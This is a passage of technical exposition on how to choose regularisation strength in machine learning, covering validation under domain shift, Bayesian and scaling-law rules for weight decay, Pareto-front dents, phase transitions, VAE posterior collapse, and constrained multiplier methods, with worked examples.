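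In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested whether a more careful use of held-out domains would help. Zaveri varied six settings of an image classifier, including weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01, and prepared 64 combinations per task. The proposed rule takes the 16 combinations with the best ordinary validation scores and scores each by its average accuracy on held-out domains minus the standard deviation across those domains. It then selects the combination with the highest score. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others.

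The rule gained an average of 0.097 percentage points over ordinary validation, with the two new datasets weighted equally and a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better on five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine. In all 14 cases, it chose a combination that scored better on the held-out training domains, but this did not reliably improve performance on the test domains.

Ordinary validation did fairly well in this study. On the two development datasets, where Zaveri tested all 64 combinations, the combination it selected was on average 0.9 points below the best one. The domains in these datasets differ in visual style or in where the photographs came from, and nobody planted a misleading cue. Validation on the training source can therefore be useful under some shifts. It is least reliable when a cue strongly predicts the answer in the source but reverses or disappears elsewhere.

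### Small groups and altered validation images

If the designer knows the spurious feature, they can also choose λ by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. This is so common that people can overlook how much a method depends on those labels. Park and colleagues point out that every method in their comparison uses group labels to choose the final model, including methods meant to train without them.

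Such choices are also noisy, because the important groups are small. If the true accuracy on a group is 80%, the standard error is about 13 points with 10 validation examples and 4 points with 100. Comparing many values of λ makes the problem worse, since the highest score is likely to include some luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes tuning a method for correcting shortcuts on CelebA. A setting of 1 had the best average group accuracy in validation, but a setting of 6 was best in the test. This setting was not a penalty strength, but the same problem would arise when choosing λ.

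*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* finds likely exceptions by applying a fixed alteration to each training image after training has finished and checking whether the prediction flips. Predictions for memorised exceptions flip much more often than predictions based on the shared cue. The method needs no group labels at any stage and no decision about when to stop an early training run. Rebalancing with the exceptions it found gave a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds five points lower than rebalancing with true group labels.

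*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) alters the validation images instead, using changes independent of those applied in training. Across six existing methods, this led to better choices than ordinary validation. The altered images can expose a shortcut only if the changes disrupt it. Changing colours, for example, would reveal a model that relies on colour, but probably not one that relies on a hospital's metal token.

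### Setting λ without a validation set

Some theories give a value of λ directly. For description length, as noted earlier, the coefficient is 1. Bayesian inference derives λ from the prior and the noise. For ridge regression with noise variance σ² and prior variance s² for each weight, the most probable weights minimise the average squared error plus a penalty with

λ = σ²/(n·s²)

In the two-feature example, the true weights are 1 and 0, so their average square is ½. Setting s² to ½ gives 2σ²/n, the best value found above, so the theory gives the right answer when its assumptions hold.

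Wrong assumptions can make λ too large or too small. If the model assumes a noise variance of 1, λ is ten times too large when the true variance is 0.1 and ten times too small when it is 10. MacKay's marginal likelihood can estimate the noise and the prior variance from the training data, but only within the form of model the designer has assumed.

In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen tested Bayesian linear regression on data whose noise was stronger for some examples than for others, while the model assumed the same noise everywhere. As the sample grew, Bayesian inference put more and more of its probability on overly complex models that predicted worse. It favored these models because a combination of them could give the observed data a higher probability than the best single model did, even though each was a poor choice on its own. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, gives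 the data less weight relative to the prior, which amounts to a stronger penalty.

The problem also affects minimum description length (MDL), as one can see from the title of an earlier paper that *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites, "Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification". Misspecification means that no model in the assumed class matches the source of the data.

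Neural networks often need the opposite correction. In training with noisy weights, the coefficient on the KL term is called the temperature, T. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) found that a network for sorting radio galaxies generalised significantly better with T far below 1, which is known as the cold-posterior effect. Liao and Gu's solver for ARC puzzles also worked better when errors on the grids counted for more than the KL term.

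The radio-galaxy paper lists several proposed explanations: a poor prior, a model that doesn't match the data, artificial variations of the training images, and the selection of cleaner examples for the dataset. Selection could matter if, for example, a dataset keeps only images that several people labeled the same way. Each label is then stronger evidence than one person's opinion, but the usual likelihood counts it as a single opinion, so the prior has too much influence.

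Inaccurate approximations can't fully explain the effect either. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it also occurs in linear regression, where the Bayesian calculation is exact. The paper interprets a benefit from cooling as a sign that the model underfits the data. It also gives cases where a mismatched model overfits and a temperature above 1 works better.

A coefficient of 1 can therefore be too strong or too weak, and we can't tell which from the theory unless we know how the model is wrong. SafeBayes estimates the correction from the data by checking how well earlier examples predict later ones. But these examples come from the same source, so a cue that holds throughout that source would pass the check.

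### How the best weight decay changes with scale

Even someone who cares only about in-distribution loss can't use the same λ for every training run. Searching for the best weight decay on a full-size large language model usually takes too much compute, so researchers have looked for rules that predict it from smaller runs.

Bergsma and colleagues start from the averaging effect of weight decay under AdamW, which the first section described. With learning rate α, the average covers roughly the updates from the last 1/(αλ) steps. If α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. As a fraction of the whole run, the length of this average is

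τ = B/(α·λ·D)

where B is the batch size, meaning the amount of text used per step, and D is the total amount of training text. They trained hundreds of models to find the best τ. It stayed constant over a wide range of batch sizes, but fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. Rearranging the formula gives the best λ. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity while the others stay fixed:

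| Change | Best weight decay is multiplied by |
| --- | --- |
| Batch size doubled | 2 |
| Learning rate doubled | ½ |
| Training text quadrupled | ½ |
| Number of parameters quadrupled | ½ |

In practice, several of these change together. In the scaling method that Bergsma and colleagues use, doubling a model's width halves the learning rate. If doubling the width also roughly quadruples the number of parameters, the two effects cancel, and the best λ stays about the same for a given amount of text.

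The rules also depend on whether training passes through the data once or repeatedly. Wang and Aitchison's 1/n rule applies to repeated passes, while the law of Bergsma and colleagues applies to a single pass. If both start from the same λ and the dataset becomes 100 times as large, the 1/n rule gives a λ ten times smaller than the single-pass law does.

Two recommendations for scaling weight decay with batch size also differ less than they appear to. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) recommends increasing weight decay (λ) in proportion to the square root of the batch size, while Bergsma and colleagues recommend increasing it in direct proportion to the batch size. But the first rule also increases the learning rate (α) by the square root. If the batch becomes four times as large, the first rule doubles both α and λ, while the second quadruples λ and leaves α unchanged, so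 the product αλ rises fourfold under both. In a test, the square-root rule did only slightly better than other ways of scaling.

A poorly scaled λ doesn't necessarily cost much in held-out loss. For a model with 610 million parameters, Bergsma and colleagues compared the standard weight decay of 0.1 with the best value at each batch size:

| Sequences per batch | Loss with λ = 0.1 | Loss with the best λ |
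| --- | --- | --- |
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 1,008 | 2.599 | 2.592 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

The largest improvement is about 1%, but adjusting λ worked better than adjusting the learning rate in six of eight cases. The law also predicted the best averaging period for runs that used about 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest ones, so for this purpose small experiments can be enough to find a good λ for a much larger model.

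Bergsma and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from SlimPajama, the same collection that supplied the training text. Their law therefore succeeds at predicting which λ ordinary validation would choose at a larger scale, but a shortcut that works throughout the collection would also lower the loss they used to fit the law.

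## Why a small change in the penalty can flip the result

Even a designer who uses good test data from the new source to choose among many values of λ might never find the wanted solution. The penalised objective is a weighted sum of loss and complexity, and there can be good solutions that don't minimise this sum at any value of λ.

### Pareto fronts and weighted sums

Suppose that training could end at any of three solutions: a shortcut with loss 0.30 and complexity 1, a middle solution with loss 0.20 and complexity 6, and the general rule with loss 0.05 and complexity 10. Each has either a lower loss or a lower complexity than each of the others. All three are therefore on the Pareto front, the set of solutions where any gain on one objective means a loss on the other. The table gives loss plus λ times complexity:

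| λ | Shortcut | Middle | Rule | Lowest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.050 | Rule |
| 0.020 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.250 | Rule |
| 0.027 | 0.327 | 0.362 | 0.320 | Rule |
| 0.029 | 0.329 | 0.374 | 0.340 | Shortcut |
| 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.550 | Shortcut |

The choice jumps from the rule to the shortcut at λ = 0.25/9, or about 0.028. The middle solution has a lower total than the shortcut only when λ is below 0.02, and a lower total than the rule only when λ is above 0.0375, so no λ selects it.

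A graph of loss against complexity shows why no λ selects the middle solution. Solutions with equal totals lie on a straight line whose steepness is λ, and minimising the total moves this line towards the bottom left until it touches only the last solution. The straight line from the shortcut to the rule has a loss of 0.161 at complexity 6. The middle solution is above it, where the front bends away from the bottom left, so the moving line always passes the middle solution before it reaches the last one, which is the shortcut or the rule. If the middle solution had a loss of 0.12, it would be below the line from the shortcut to the rule, and any λ between 0.0175 and 0.036 would select it.

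The solution in the dent may be the general rule. In the earlier invented case, the shortcut took 200 bits and the environment-specific model 20,000. If the rule took 18,000 bits instead of 2,000, with the same excess of 0.05 bits per example, its total would be lower than the shortcut's only for λ below 0.000014, and lower than the environment-specific model's only for λ above 0.000025. No λ meets both conditions, so no penalty strength would select the rule, whatever the size of the dataset.

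Dents don't occur when the loss and the penalty are both convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the weights. In ridge regression, both are convex and the weights change smoothly with λ, so a finer search is enough. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

### Two ends and nothing between

Degrave and Korshunova (2021) argue in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* that dents are a common and unnoticed reason tuning fails. In a toy problem, they minimised one loss plus α times another. Different values of α gave different compromises with one model, but with another model every run minimised only one of the losses, even though the losses and the optimiser were the same.

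Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, adapt an example from Degrave and Korshunova that is easy to check by hand. Let the model have one setting x, between 0° and 90°, with loss cos x and complexity sin x. The total is

cos x + c·sin x

At 0° the total is 1, and at 90° it is c. Every angle in between has a higher total than at least one end. For example, when c = 1, the total is 1 at both ends and 1.41 at 45°. The best solution is therefore 90° for any c below 1 and 0° for any c above 1, though every angle is on the Pareto front.

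With gradient descent, the result also depends on the starting point. The total is highest where tan x = c and falls on both sides. With c = 0.5 the peak is at about 27°, so a run that starts at 20° moves down to 0°, where the total is 1, even though the total at the other end is 0.5. Changing c mostly changes how many starting points lead to each end.

Degrave and Korshunova add that most real fronts probably have both dents and bulges, so a slight change in α can move the result from one bulge to another. Nobody can plot the whole front for a large network, and people usually watch only the total loss, so a dent would look like a setting that needs more tuning. The geometry is sound, but a toy problem doesn't show how often large networks have dents that matter.

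Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, give a reason to think that searching for good fixed weights is often enough. They trained networks to translate English into two languages at once, and compared fixed shares of examples from each language with five more elaborate methods that adjust the balance during training. For French with Chinese, and for French with German, every elaborate method reached a trade-off between the two languages that fixed weights could also reach. For French with Romanian, which had far less data, a fixed 30–70 split gave better test results than all five methods.

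On street scenes, where a network had to label objects and estimate depth, fixed weights also did better than the elaborate methods. On CelebA, the methods performed about equally, with average test errors of 9.1% to 9.5%, and the learning rate and weight decay mattered much more than the choice of method. In the translation tests, results varied six to seven times as much across a coarse search of learning rates as across random seeds. Xin and colleagues suspect that many reported gains over fixed weights came from poorly tuned baselines.

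This is good evidence about balancing two tasks, but weaker evidence about complexity. Xin and colleagues traded one task's loss against another's, and the elaborate methods were not designed to hold a loss at a chosen level. If those methods also miss solutions in a dent, comparing them with fixed weights won't reveal the dent. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) determines mathematically when weighted sums can reach the whole front for linear models that learn several tasks, and concludes that in general they can't. Xin and colleagues also concede that their search over weights took a prohibitive amount of computation.

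### L2 penalties in deep networks

There is more direct evidence of jumps for L2 penalties. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that as λ changes, a network can switch between learning features and learning nothing. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the switch as continuous in shallow networks and abrupt in deeper ones.

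A chain of single weights shows why depth matters. Let the output r be the product of k weights, and let the loss be ½(1 − r)², so that the right output is 1. For a given r, the sum of squared weights is smallest when all the weights are equal, and it is then k·r^(2/k). Minimising the loss plus λ times this sum gives:

| Layers | Penalty | Best output as λ rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | λr² | Shrinks gradually but never reaches 0 |
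| 2 | 2λr | Shrinks steadily and reaches 0 at λ = 0.5 |
| 3 | 3λr^(2/3) | Shrinks to 0.5, then jumps to 0 at λ = 0.198 |
| 4 | 4λr^(1/2) | Shrinks to 0.67, then jumps to 0 at λ = 0.136 |

With four layers, the best output is never between 0 and 0.67, whatever the value of λ. A deep chain needs relatively large weights to produce even a small output, so a weak version of the feature adds a lot to the penalty and improves the fit only a little. This may be why Manir and Rupa's four-layer network learned modular addition at λ = 0.001 but failed even to fit its training data at 0.002.

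*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) identifies five such jumps in a network that classifies digits. Each occurs at a critical penalty strength, where two minima have the same penalised loss. Above that strength, the minimum with smaller weights has the lower penalised loss. At each jump the network gains or loses particular features, and its accuracy on the corresponding digits changes. A designer who increases λ slightly to remove a spurious feature could therefore abruptly lose a useful one.

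### Posterior collapse in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder's decoder turns codes back into data. In posterior collapse, the decoder ignores the code and produces the same average output for every input. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this happens.

Suppose the data vary in one direction, with variance s. Let v be the error variance used in the decoder's likelihood, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Now suppose a collapsed code z starts to depend slightly on the input x, so that its mean is b·x and the decoder outputs a·z.

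1. To leading order, the reconstruction term changes by (a² − 2abs)/(2v). The best choice is a = bs, which lowers the term by b²s²/(2v).
2. The KL penalty rises by βb²s/2.
3. The change lowers the total only if the first amount is larger than the second, which requires s > βv.

When the data vary in many directions, the code stays collapsed if βv exceeds the largest variance in any one direction. Li and colleagues also derive this condition for nonlinear networks. They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to 8 × 8 grey pixels, where the largest variance was 23.78, and on Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, where it was 22.15. In both cases the information in the code reached zero near the predicted point, although one network was fully connected and the other convolutional.

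The KL curves that Li and colleagues fitted fall gradually and reach zero with a kink, although the paper describes a discontinuity. On the clothing images, the fitted KL term is about 3.8 at β = 1, 0.7 at β = 10 and 0.04 at β = 20. The parts of the code also appear to shut down one after another as the penalty rises. A search over β could therefore find partly informative codes in these experiments, but only below the threshold.

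The condition depends on how much the data vary in each direction, not on how useful the variation is. In bird photographs, the background accounts for more of the variation between pixels than small details of the bird do, so a strong KL penalty would probably remove those details first. A designer who wants to stop the model from using the background as a shortcut would want the background removed first.

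### The information bottleneck with fixed labels

In the information bottleneck, training maximises I(Z;Y) − β·I(Z;X), where Z is the code, X the input and Y the label. The jump is easy to derive from this formula. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) considers labels that are a fixed function of the input. Most classification datasets are like this, since each image usually appears once, with one label.

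The code can't reveal more about the label than about the input, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X). It also can't reveal more than the label contains, which is H bits. The objective is therefore at most

(1 − β)·I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β)·H

A code that copies the label reaches the maximum score for every penalty weight β between 0 and 1. With ten equally common digits, the label entropy H is 3.32 bits, and a code that keeps half of this information scores half as much at every such β. At β = 1, codes that keep all, some or none of the label information tie, and above 1 the best code is empty. The trade-off front here is straight instead of curving inward, but changing β still moves the best code from one end to the other. If labels are almost a fixed function of the input, the optimum stays close to the same point.

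On MNIST, Kolchinsky and colleagues found only three kinds of solution as they varied β: a code without compression, a code with one tight cluster per digit, and an empty code. The theory correctly predicted the jump to the empty code, but the jump came at a β of about 0.45 instead of 1, a difference they attributed to practical details of training.

Squaring the compression term, which gives I(Z;Y) − β·I(Z;X)², made it possible to reach the compromises between prediction and compression. On the straight part of the front, the best code then carries 1/(2β) units of information, which changes smoothly with β. With this objective, the number of clusters the network formed fell from 10 to 6, 3 and then 1 as β rose from 0.05 to 2.

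But the new solutions weren't especially useful. One three-cluster code put the 1s in one cluster, the 7s in another, and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. A code that copies the label half the time and is blank otherwise would also count as an optimal compromise.

### Gradual penalties, free bits and learned weights

A simple remedy is to start with a weak penalty and raise it during training. For the KL term, this is called KL annealing. It can help in the four-layer chain, where at λ = 0.15 the empty solution has the lowest total, 0.500, but a useful minimum also exists, with an output of 0.62 and a total of 0.545. If training starts at λ = 0.15 with every weight at 0.5, the weights shrink to zero. But the network stays at the useful minimum if it first learns the right output without a penalty and λ then rises slowly to 0.15.

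Annealing therefore works here by leaving the network at a solution that doesn't minimise the final objective, much as Hinton and van Camp found with their noisy weights. Above λ = 0.192 the useful minimum disappears, and the network collapses however slowly the penalty rises. The designer must now choose a schedule as well as the final strength. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, say that hand-made schedules may not work well when the model or dataset changes, so each new case can require an extensive search.

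Free bits protects a minimum amount of information from the KL penalty. Instead of adding up the KL terms for the parts of the code, the objective adds up

max(κ, KLⱼ)

where κ is the free allowance for part j. Below κ the penalty has no slope, so it doesn't push that part of the code towards zero. With eight parts and κ = 0.5, the code can carry 4 units of information without any extra penalty. The designer has to choose κ, and the allowance applies equally to information about the background and about the bird.

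Another option is to learn the weights of the losses during training. *You Only Train Once* (Sakaridis, 2025) treats them as extra network parameters. If gradient descent could change the weights freely, it would lower the total loss by shrinking them all towards zero. Sakaridis prevents this by requiring them to be positive and add up to 1, and also adds a term that favours equal weights.

In a test on estimating depth from photographs, one such run scored 71.1% on the main depth measure, slightly better than the 70.4% of the best of nine runs with fixed weights. In labelling street scenes, the scores were 45.3% and 44.5%. These are useful gains for a single training run. But the method adds two settings, and five runs that started with different loss weights ended with two different sets of weights, one of which gave a loss almost no weight. The result therefore depended partly on the choice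 of initial loss weights, instead of on the choice of fixed ones.

Sakaridis combined task losses and left ordinary weight decay fixed, so the results don't cover complexity penalties, and the method may not suit them. If the objective is p·loss + (1 − p)·complexity, its slope in p is loss minus complexity, so gradient descent shifts weight to whichever is smaller. With a loss of 0.05 and a complexity of 10, it would steadily reduce the penalty's weight, limited only by the term that favours equal weights. Measuring complexity in different units could make it increase the penalty's weight instead.

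### Training to a target loss

The most direct remedy is to drop the weighted sum, set a limit on the loss, and look for the simplest solution that meets it. In the example with three solutions, a limit of 0.10 selects the rule, 0.20 selects the middle solution, and 0.30 selects the shortcut. Every solution on the front can be selected with some limit, including any in a dent.

Multiplier methods apply this idea with gradient descent. Let t be the target, C(w) the complexity and μ a multiplier that training adjusts. At each step the program computes

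k = μ + d·(loss(w) − t)

w ← w − α·[∇C(w) + k·∇loss(w)]

μ ← max(0, μ + η·(loss(w) − t))

where α and η are step sizes and d is a damping strength. If the loss is above the target, μ grows and fitting the data becomes more important. If the loss is below the target, μ falls and the network can become simpler. With η and d at zero, this is an ordinary penalised objective with λ = 1/μ.

Damping is necessary in a dent. In their follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova show that without damping, the method swings back and forth. While the loss is above its target, μ grows, and it is still large when the loss reaches the target, so the network overshoots. By the time μ has fallen, the network has moved too far the other way. John Platt and Alan Barr introduced the damped version to machine learning in the late 1980s.

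In the example with loss cos x and complexity sin x, a target loss of 0.6 puts the wanted solution at about 53°. The curvature of the objective there is 0.64d − 1.25, where d is the strength of the damping. Without damping, the curvature is negative, so the wanted solution is a peak and the network moves away from it. When d is above about 2, the wanted solution becomes a valley. Ramirez and colleagues tested the mirror image of this problem, with a limit on sin x instead of cos x, and a damped method found the right solution at every limit they tried.

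Pedro (2023), in *Constrained Optimization for Neural Networks*, describes the use of the damped method to correct fast simulations of particle collisions, and says the method converges reliably for any front. But the theorem he presents guarantees convergence only if damping is strong enough and training starts, and stays, in a region around the solution. For a large network, nobody knows whether training starts in such a region.

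The multiplier method can have a large practical advantage over a fixed penalty even when the trade-off curve has no dent. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty strengths, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of this target. The multiplier method came that close with 15 of the same 20 values as its step size η. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalised run closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty strength, so the result shows that the multiplier method is easier to tune, not that it finds solutions a penalty can't. In another test, finding a penalty strength that removed half of a network's weights took seven training runs.

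GECO, Rezende and Viola's method, applies the same idea to variational autoencoders. *GENESIS* (2019) describes training as minimising the KL term while requiring the reconstruction to be at least as good as a chosen level. *Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* (2019) describes the algorithm as descent on the network's weights and ascent on the multiplier, as in the update rules above. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) combines GECO with an L0 penalty to narrow the code during training.

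*Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* points out that the objective is guaranteed to be the usual bound on the data's log-probability only when the penalty's multiplier is 1, or a scaled version of that bound when the multiplier is between 0 and 1. Description length counts a bit used to describe the model the same as a bit used to describe the data, and any multiplier other than 1 removes that equality.

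Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a regulariser better than a constraint when there is no clear limit to impose. They also warn that random batches make the multiplier fluctuate, and that a network can meet a target on its training data but miss it on new data. A target loss replaces λ with t, which someone still has to choose.

The target loss is at least in units a person can judge. In a yes-or-no task where 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the lowest average loss a network can reach without memorising is about 0.20, so a lower target would force it to store some of the wrong labels. A background detector that finds the true class 90% of the time would agree with 86% of the labels and have a loss of about 0.40. A target of 0.25 therefore excludes the detector, unless the network also memorises some of the labels it gets wrong. But if the background matches the bird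 in every photograph, the detector can reach 0.20 too. It then meets any target that the intended rule meets, and training towards such a target will favour whichever of the two is simpler.
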